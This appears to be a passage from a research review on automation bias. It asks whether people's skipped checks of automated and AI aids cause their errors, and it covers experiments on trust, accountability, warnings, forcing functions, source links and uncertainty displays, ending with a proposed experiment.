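Errors and skipped checks can go together for at least four reasons, which predict different things:

| Explanation | What records of checking should show | Would a full check have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Looking less causes the error | Errors follow skipped evidence and are rare when people saw it | Yes |
| Trust, workload or something else causes both | Errors and skipped checks go together, but not among people who are alike in that factor | No |
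| The person decides first and then stops looking | Looking is normal up to the decision and then ends early | Only if the evidence changed the person's mind |
| The aid changes how people process evidence | People with an aid err more than people without one who looked at the same evidence | Not by itself |

More than one explanation can apply to the same error. A hurried person may skip one reading, take in little of the next, and stop checking once the aid's answer seems good enough.

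A common cause can by itself produce a convincing link between checking and errors. Suppose that half of a group of 100 people are careful and half are careless. Careful people check 90% of the time and err 10% of the time, while careless people check 30% of the time and err 50% of the time. Within each half, the error rate is the same whether or not people check. Of the 60 people who check, 12 err, or 20%. Of the 40 who don't, 18 err, or 45%. Checking seems to cut the error rate by more than half, although it has no effect in this example.

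In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the students who followed a wrong diagnosis had already opened far fewer of the needed readings than the other students on nine earlier faults. Their decision about the later diagnosis can't have caused that gap, because it came afterward. But a settled policy of relying on the aid could have caused it, and so could a lack of care or knowledge.

By contrast, in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the students who caught the aid's error slowed down only once the aid was wrong, so noticing the conflict probably made them look longer.

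In Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment, the controllers who missed a conflict had looked at the radar less with the aid than without it. Strong trust in this particular aid could explain both the reduced looking and the missed conflict, but general carelessness can't explain why they looked less with the aid.

There is also evidence that aids change how people process what they see. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 18 of the 42 students with an aid got the last fault wrong, compared with one of the 14 without an aid, although most of the 18 had opened every reading they needed. A heavier workload is an unlikely reason, because students with aids seem to have had more attention to spare. Students' workload ratings fell most with the most automated aid, and students with aids became better at recording a reading on time every minute, while those without one did not.

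### How many errors followed an incomplete check?

Three AutoCAMS experiments sorted the students who followed a wrong diagnosis by whether they had opened every reading they needed.

| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, after an incomplete check | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 17 of 23 | about 14 | 82% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 | 7 | 39% |
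| Manzey and colleagues, with recall questions | 11 of 88 | 6 | 55% |
| Together | 46 of 153 | about 27 | 59% |

(Bahner and colleagues give their share only as 80%, which could also mean 13 students. The total would then be 57%.)

The other 19 students had opened every reading they needed, so opening more could not have helped them. Skipped readings can therefore account for at most about 59% of these errors. That figure depends heavily on which experiments it includes, because Bahner's students skipped far more readings than students in the other two experiments. Where most people skip readings, most errors will follow skipped readings, even if skipping causes few of them.

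Attention could have played a part in more than 59% of the errors, because a person who opens a reading without taking it in has also failed to attend to it. In the recall experiment, four of the five students who erred after a complete check could not report correctly what they had opened. Nobody questioned the 14 such students in the other two experiments. If all 14 also failed to take in what they opened, attention could have played a part in 45 of the 46 errors.

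The figure also does not prove that full checks would have prevented the 27 errors. Some of those students might have followed the aid even after opening all the readings, as the other 19 did.

### The students who did not err

To estimate how many errors full checking would have prevented, researchers also need to know how many students checked incompletely and still rejected the wrong diagnosis. The table shows why, using the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues. In that experiment, 24 students with an aid rejected the wrong diagnosis. The numbers in the first column are invented. The last column is based on the assumption that students who skipped readings would have erred as often as the complete checkers if they had opened them all.

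| Of the 24, how many checked incompletely? | Error rate after an incomplete check | Error rate after a complete check | Errors that full checks would have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 31% | 4.8 of 18 |
| 4 | 64% | 35% | 3.1 of 18 |
| 9 | 44% | 42% | 0.2 of 18 |

In every row, seven errors follow an incomplete check, but the number caused by the skipped readings ranges from almost five to almost none. Manzey and colleagues found no significant difference between students who erred and students who did not in the share of needed readings they opened. That result fits the last row best, although a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

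The same reasoning lowers the maximum share of errors that complete checks could have prevented in all three experiments. That share is highest if every student who rejected a wrong diagnosis had checked it completely. Even then, the error rate after a complete check would have been 33% in Bahner's experiment (3 of 9), 31% in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues (11 of 35), and 6% in the recall experiment (5 of 82). At those rates, complete checks would have prevented about 20 of the 46 errors, or 43%. The share would be lower if students who skip readings are also less attentive when they do look.

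The best case is also unlikely to be true. In the recall experiment, 44 students had not seen the aid fail before. Manzey and colleagues write that almost all of them skipped some checks, but only nine followed the wrong diagnosis. The students may have skipped those checks on earlier, correct diagnoses, so this result does not give the number needed for the first column of the table. It does show that occasionally skipping a reading is a poor predictor of who will err.

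### Wrong advice compared with missing advice

When an aid fails to give advice, people have nothing to follow. If people err mainly because a reliable aid has made them inattentive over time, missing advice should do about as much harm as wrong advice.

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the two in a process control simulation. An aid gave perfect advice for several trials, then without warning gave one group wrong advice and another group none. A control group never had an aid. Earlier comparisons had confounded the type of error with how much people expected it, so in this study the error was the aid's first failure for both aided groups.

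Correct advice made diagnosis faster and more accurate and lowered workload. When the advice disappeared, people took longer and were somewhat less accurate. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Wickens and colleagues attribute the harm from missing advice to complacency and the harm from wrong advice to automation bias.

Both groups had the same history with a perfect aid, so any inattention or loss of practice it caused should have been similar. The additional errors must therefore come from the wrong answer on the screen, which counts against the simple explanation that earlier habits caused all the errors.

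But the result doesn't show how the wrong advice hurt performance. Without advice, people have to look at the raw data to reach any diagnosis, while wrong advice lets them skip the data. Wrong advice can also change how they interpret the data they do look at, or make a weak first impression feel like a final decision. The differences in accuracy, speed and workload are consistent with all three explanations.

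### Does trust explain both?

Trust is an obvious candidate for a common cause. It would have to make people look less and also lead to errors in some other way, such as by making them discount what they see. If trust leads to errors only by making people look less, then looking less is still a cause of the errors.

Some evidence links trust to looking. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention Allocation* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments in which automation helped people monitor a system. People with more trust in the automation's performance looked at the monitoring task less often. Trust in how the automation worked, or in its purpose, showed no such relationship.

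Studies of automated driving suggest the same. *Keep Your Scanners Peeled* found a consistent relationship between trust and gaze in 35 people who did another visually demanding task while a simulated car drove itself. *Eye-Tracking Characteristics* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Gold in which people who reported more trust monitored the automation less often.

The causation behind these correlations could also run in the other direction. Someone who looks less sees fewer of the aid's failures and so has less reason to distrust it.

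Following people over time helps only a little in identifying the cause. Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, had 75 people do a tracking task in three sessions while monitoring a system with an aid that was 70% reliable. Over time, people trusted the aid's performance more and looked at the monitoring task less, whether the experimenters described the aid as automation or as an autonomous agent. Practice could explain part of the drop in looking, since people may learn to read a display in fewer looks. Boredom could also reduce looking, even if trust had no effect.

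The decline doesn't always occur, either. In the experiment by Onnasch and colleagues, students whose alarm caught 68.75% of malfunctions looked at the gauges more from block to block. That experiment lasted only half an hour, and people may first learn that an aid is unreliable and relax later. The aids may also have made different kinds of errors across studies.

In the recall experiment by Manzey and colleagues, one group of students received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start, and their trust dropped sharply. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. If checking simply followed trust, they should have checked less as their trust recovered, but they went on opening about 97% of the needed readings. The early failure may have left them with a habit of checking that no longer depended on how they felt about the aid.

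Wang and colleagues used eye movements to predict whether people trusted an aid too much, too little or about as much as it deserved. They analyzed data from ten people, who accepted or rejected alerts from a system at four levels of reliability. The lengths of fixations and of the jumps between them improved the prediction. However, before each session the experimenters told participants how reliable the system was, which could have changed both their trust and their eye movements. Participants also rated their trust only after every six decisions, and a model filled in the ratings in between. The method might be useful for spotting misplaced trust, but a successful prediction doesn't show what caused the eye movements.

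Trust may also only weakly predict what people do. Slides from a 2021 National Academies event describe the correlation between trust in automation and dependence on it as positive but often low, and warn against using one as a stand-in for the other. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 military aviators did four tasks at once in four trials, with automation available for each task. Neither their general tendency to trust technology nor their trust in this system predicted how they used it. With so few people, though, the study could have missed a modest relationship.

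Aviators were more likely to follow a prompt to turn on the automation when they reported a higher workload. A busy person has less time to look at raw data and more reason to accept help, so workload could well cause both skipped checks and errors. But turning on automation differs from accepting a wrong answer, and the experiment did not measure where the aviators looked.

### Separating the effect of looking from the rest

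A *mediation analysis* splits an aid's effect on errors into an indirect part, which works by changing how much people look, and a direct part, which covers everything else. When a person either makes a check or doesn't, a simple formula for the indirect part is

(share who check without the aid − share who check with it) × (error rate without a check − error rate with one)

The rough estimate for the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues used this kind of calculation. Incorrect alerts reduced look-ups of the dangerous medicine by 31.7 percentage points. Multiplying this by the gap in error rates gives an indirect part of 0.317 × 36.9 = 11.7 points using the error rates for incorrect alerts, or 0.317 × 22.1 = 7.0 points using those for no alerts. By this estimate, missed look-ups account for between about a quarter and two-fifths of the 30-point increase in errors.

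To treat these shares as causes, researchers have to make several assumptions:

- *The conditions differ only in the aid.* Random assignment can ensure this on average.
- *Nothing unmeasured affects both looking and errors.* Random assignment of the aid does not ensure this, because people still choose whether to look. If careful students open the page more and also think harder, the analysis gives the page too much credit. If students skip the page because they already know the medicine, it gives the page too little.
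- *The aid does not change a common cause of looking and errors.* An aid can raise trust or lower workload, and either may affect both. Adjusting for trust would then remove part of the aid's own effect, but leaving it out would mix the effect of trust with that of looking.
- *Looking comes before the decision.* If people decide first, the amount of looking is a result of the decision and can't explain it.
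- *The measure captures what matters about looking.* An opened page may go unread. If the analysis counts only opened pages, it puts errors from looking without seeing in the direct part, although they are failures of attention.

The term "mediator" can cause confusion. Ranes and colleagues list a general propensity to trust automation among the mediators between trust and performance. But people have that propensity before they encounter a particular aid, so it makes more sense as a possible common cause of their trust and their performance.

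The recall experiment is of little use for a mediation analysis, even though students were randomly assigned to meet an early wrong diagnosis or not. In the two groups with published figures for checking, students with and without this experience differed by only one error, so there is almost no effect to split into direct and indirect parts. The early failure could also have made students read more attentively, which a count of opened readings would not show.

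Researchers can address some of these problems with a trial-by-trial model, which tests whether the same person errs more often when they skip a check. This holds the person's general carefulness and knowledge constant, but the trials can still differ. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students completed 97.6% of the necessary checking steps for the simplest faults, 93.1% for moderately complex ones, and 91.1% for those that also required a test of the system. If complex faults are also easier to get wrong, errors will be more common on trials with skipped checks even if the checks make no difference.

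Such a model also requires the aid to give each person many wrong answers, and people who see that many will stop expecting it to be right. The AutoCAMS experiments instead tested each student on a single wrong diagnosis, often the first error they had seen the aid make. Each person sees a first error only once, so researchers can't compare how the same person handles it with and without a full check.

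## Does making people check more prevent the errors?

Researchers can change how much people check an automated aid, for example by warning them about it or moving the raw data closer, and then see whether errors change too. Randomly assigning who gets the warning should make the groups similar in trust, knowledge and carefulness at the start, which removes the main weakness of studies that only record checking.

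Another weakness is that a reminder may reduce errors in ways other than making people check. Suppose it raises the share of people who check from 40% to 60% and lowers the error rate from 30% to 25%. If it worked only by making people check, then for every 100 people, 20 additional checks would prevent 5 errors. But if it also made people read more closely or trust the aid less, those changes would account for some of the drop, and this estimate would overstate the effect of checking.

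### Gauges placed where people were already looking

Duley and colleagues (1997) superimposed the engine gauges of a flight simulation on its tracking task, which people had to watch to perform. This put the raw data in their line of sight, but they still detected fewer malfunctions when an automated routine monitored the engine than when they monitored it themselves.

If people missed malfunctions only because they were looking elsewhere, this difference should have disappeared. The overlapping symbols may have made the gauges harder to read, but the symbols overlapped both with and without automation, so this does not explain the difference.

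The experiment changed where people's eyes pointed, but not necessarily whether they checked the gauges. They may have followed the target and ignored the gauges drawn over it, as can happen with head-up displays. The result is therefore evidence against an explanation based on eye position alone, but not against one based on attention.

### Making people accountable

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tried to change people's motivation. Their 181 participants did a simulated flying task with an aid whose messages they could cross-check on a second monitor. Those who expected to answer for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. According to *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), a later study of hiring decisions, the same participants also verified the aid's recommendations more.

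The experiment is good evidence that accountability can reduce errors, but it does not show how much of the reduction came from the additional checks. Checking rose and errors fell, as one would expect if skipped checks cause errors. People who want to be accurate may check more gauges, but they may also read each one more attentively and think longer when a gauge contradicts the aid.

Accountability does not always help. It made no significant difference to the airline pilots studied by Mosier and colleagues. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid only if they were not held accountable. The accountable students may have caught more of the aid's mistakes by looking harder at the images,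 or they may have become less willing to follow it.

### Telling people to verify

Accountability gives people a reason to check but no direct instructions. Skitka tested such instructions in the second experiment of the NASA report, in which 144 students did the flying task alone or in pairs. The aid missed six events and gave six wrong recommendations.

The experimenters told a third of the crews that they could verify the aid's recommendations against the gauges and map, and another third that they must. They also required the remaining third to verify, but first explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all crews saw the word "Verify" next to every recommendation.

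Neither the prompt nor having a partner had a significant effect on either kind of error. Crews who could verify but didn't have to followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong recommendations. Those who had to verify followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. Crews who had learned about the errors followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group. Skitka reports that they also did better than the crews who only had to verify, but scores varied so much within the groups of about 32 crews that this smaller difference could be due to chance.

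The lesson did not reduce omission errors, so it probably did not make students monitor more in general. Students had to watch the gauges without a prompt to catch an event the aid missed, but they could avoid a commission error by checking the gauges only when the aid prompted them and believing what they read. The lesson may have led them to make that check, or it may have taught them what to do about a conflict they would have noticed anyway. Nobody recorded where students looked, so we cannot tell from the errors alone which explanation is right.

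In 2001, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published a companion study of professional pilots flying in two-person crews. Training and prompts brought no benefit there.

General warnings about AI have a similarly poor record. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment in which medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as often whether or not they saw a warning that it can make mistakes. In other research, people verified errors better after reading a description of where a particular AI system tends to fail. Such a description tells them which answers to check, while a general warning applies equally to every answer and so gives them no reason to check one more than another. (In AutoCAMS, too, people who had experienced a particular kind of failure checked more only for that kind.)

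### Errors in a hiring dashboard

Kupfer and colleagues recorded both checking and decisions. They had 93 people, mostly psychology students, choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with up to ten minutes per job. A dashboard rated the applicants but made three mistakes for each job. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and it underrated a third because it did not recognize an academic title.

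These mistakes were not visible on the overview page. To find them, people had to open an applicant's own page, which led to detail pages on education, abilities and personality. Those pages led to the transcript of the applicant's conversation with a chatbot.

One group received basic instructions. The second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. The third group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasons afterward.

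| Average | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages visited, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages visited, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Transcript pages visited, second job | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

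The warning led people to visit significantly more detail pages for the first job and more transcript pages for the second. They also rated their own choices higher than the group with basic instructions rated theirs, but did not choose significantly more suitable applicants. The message about responsibility had no significant effect on checking or choices. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that students in an experiment expect the experimenters to evaluate them anyway, so telling them they are responsible adds little.

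The warning seems to have changed what people read more than how long they read. The average times for all the pages beyond the overview add up to 231 seconds with the warning and 310 without it for the first job, and 337 and 344 seconds for the second. People who got the warning spent more of this time on details and transcripts, and less on the applicants' main pages, which had some of the relevant information.

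Kupfer and colleagues also varied how much the overview page summarized. Some people saw a single matching score for each applicant, and others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those with the single score spent less time on the overview page, perhaps because there was less to read. But they did not check the other pages significantly more or less, or choose better or worse applicants.

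Across all the groups, people who visited more detail pages chose more suitable applicants, with a correlation of .49 for the first job and .34 for the second. Kupfer and colleagues conclude that checking influences the quality of decisions. But people decided for themselves how much to read, so conscientious people might have both read more and chosen better.

The randomly assigned warning offers a better test, but the experiment was too small to be decisive. If the correlations were entirely causal, the extra detail pages people visited because of the warning should have led to about 0.25 more suitable choices for the first job and 0.14 more for the second. The actual differences were 0.29 more and 0.07 fewer. With about 30 people in each group, these results are compatible with both the predicted benefit and no benefit. Most people also chose at least four of the five suitable applicants,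 which left little room for improvement.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Unlike a warning, which people can ignore, a *cognitive forcing function* interrupts them before they can accept the aid's answer, for example by hiding that answer until they have given their own. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in one-off decisions, such designs have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But in research on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, with 373 participants, three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking. These may be the people designers most want to reach.

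Forcing people to think also has drawbacks. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people have often found the designs that most reduce overreliance frustrating or cumbersome. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) argues that mandatory verification can use up scarce time, become "ceremonial", or make people more attached to a mistaken first view.

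The AutoCAMS students who opened every reading without taking in what it showed are a good example of checking as a formality. There is also some evidence that people stick to their first answers, since Kunar's volunteers missed more of the correctly marked cancers when they answered before seeing the marks.

People who commit to an answer first have to look at the case, but they may still not check the AI's answer. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people guessed the answer to a question before seeing a language model's guess, then moved their estimates toward the model's. Some also saw arguments the model had written for both possible answers. These arguments did not improve accuracy overall, but in an exploratory analysis, people who saw them were more accurate when the model's guess was wrong. Arguments for both sides may therefore help people resist a wrong answer, but they are useful only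 if they don't also lead people to reject too many correct ones.

### Putting sources next to the claim

Designers can also make checking easier. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged an AI system's verdicts on eight claims of the kind fact-checking websites investigate. They could open two documents behind each verdict with one click, in the same window. Participants named these documents as the most useful source of information whether the AI was right or wrong, certain or uncertain. They used the documents less when the system also gave an explanation in ordinary language, but went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate.

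The researchers had first tried the task on a few people without a time limit, asking whether each claim was true. These people often read the documents and ignored the AI. To get people to engage with the AI, the researchers then limited them to five minutes per claim and asked whether to use its verdict or do more research. So how much people check depends on the question they are asked as well as on the effort of opening a document.

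Sources can also reduce errors when people rarely check them. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people followed fewer wrong answers when the AI listed sources, although they clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time. The earlier researchers had chosen accurate, high-quality sources, and Warren and colleagues suggest that the sources' credibility may have helped more than their contents. If the experiment had recorded only errors, the improvement would have looked like a benefit of checking.

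Whether explanations help seems to depend on how much effort checking takes. *AI Watchdog* describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Explanations can also increase checking without clearly improving decisions, as with the chest X-ray cards tested by Han and colleagues.

### Showing how uncertain the answer is

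An AI system can also show how confident it is, so that people know which answers to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this with 192 people who each answered eight difficult medical questions. A language model answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. People could open links in the answer or search the web in the same window, and the experimenters logged both.

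One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, red shading on each uncertain word, or a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer with a score for each argument. The diagram had the largest effect on checking.

| Estimated average | No uncertainty shown | Diagram of arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a link | 55.7% | 31.8% |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | 24.7% |
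| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 66.9% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 64.6% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 3.96 |

People with the diagram checked much less than people without it but were about as accurate, and both groups agreed with the AI's wrong answers about 52% of the time. The two groups also spent about the same time on each question. This seems to be evidence that less checking need not cause more errors.

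However, the experimenters had chosen questions that are hard to answer with a search engine. One participant reported checking the answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right. If checking rarely reveals the right answer, people lose little accuracy by skipping it. The diagram also gave arguments against the AI's answer, which could have partly made up for the skipped checks. And with 384 answers in each group, a drop in accuracy of a few percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

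Unlike the diagram, the shaded words did not significantly reduce checking, but people who saw them agreed with the AI more often (73.0%), again without becoming more accurate. It took a measure of agreement to detect this change and a count of link clicks to detect the effect of the diagram.

A confidence score could lead some people to skip a check, because they assume the system has already done it, and others to make one. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users for *When Should I Trust This?*. One took high confidence to mean that the system had double-checked its answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Another said the score would help decide how much research to do.

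In that study's main experiment, with 5,151 people, confidence scores and sources had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy an answer seemed. These effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. The experiment measured impressions, so it cannot show whether the scores and sources made anyone check more or choose better.

### An experiment that could settle the question

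All of these interventions change something besides checking, and most change checking only slightly. A better experiment would directly randomize which participants see the evidence that contradicts the aid.

AutoCAMS would suit such an experiment because researchers know which readings expose a wrong diagnosis. Participants would first work with the same aid through, say, 15 correct diagnoses, and rate their trust and workload. The aid would then give a wrong diagnosis. The program would open the reading that exposes the error for a randomly chosen half of the participants and an irrelevant reading for the rest, for ten seconds in both cases. All participants could still open any other readings.

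Because everyone would have had the same experience with the aid, and the readings would be assigned at random, the two groups should trust the aid equally on average. The irrelevant reading would also equalize workload and interruption. Any difference in errors would then have to come from the evidence itself. Another group should see a correct diagnosis under the same two conditions, to show whether the additional look also makes people reject good advice.

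This design would also need far fewer people than a study of a reminder. In the invented example at the start, the error rate works out to 40% for people who skip the check and 15% for people who make it. Researchers would need about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the reminder's effect, a drop in the error rate from 30% to 25%. If the program opened the decisive reading for everyone in one group, that group's error rate would fall from 30% to 15%, and about 120 people per group would be enough.

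If people who saw the decisive reading made as many errors as people who did not, skipped checks would not be the cause. Asking people right after the decision to recall details they could not infer from the diagnosis would then help show whether they had taken in the reading.

A reading that appears automatically may have less effect than one a person decides to open, as the superimposed gauges suggest. To test this, researchers could tell another group to open the decisive reading themselves, without explaining why. If that group made fewer errors than people who had the reading opened for them, looking for evidence would matter as well as having it in view.
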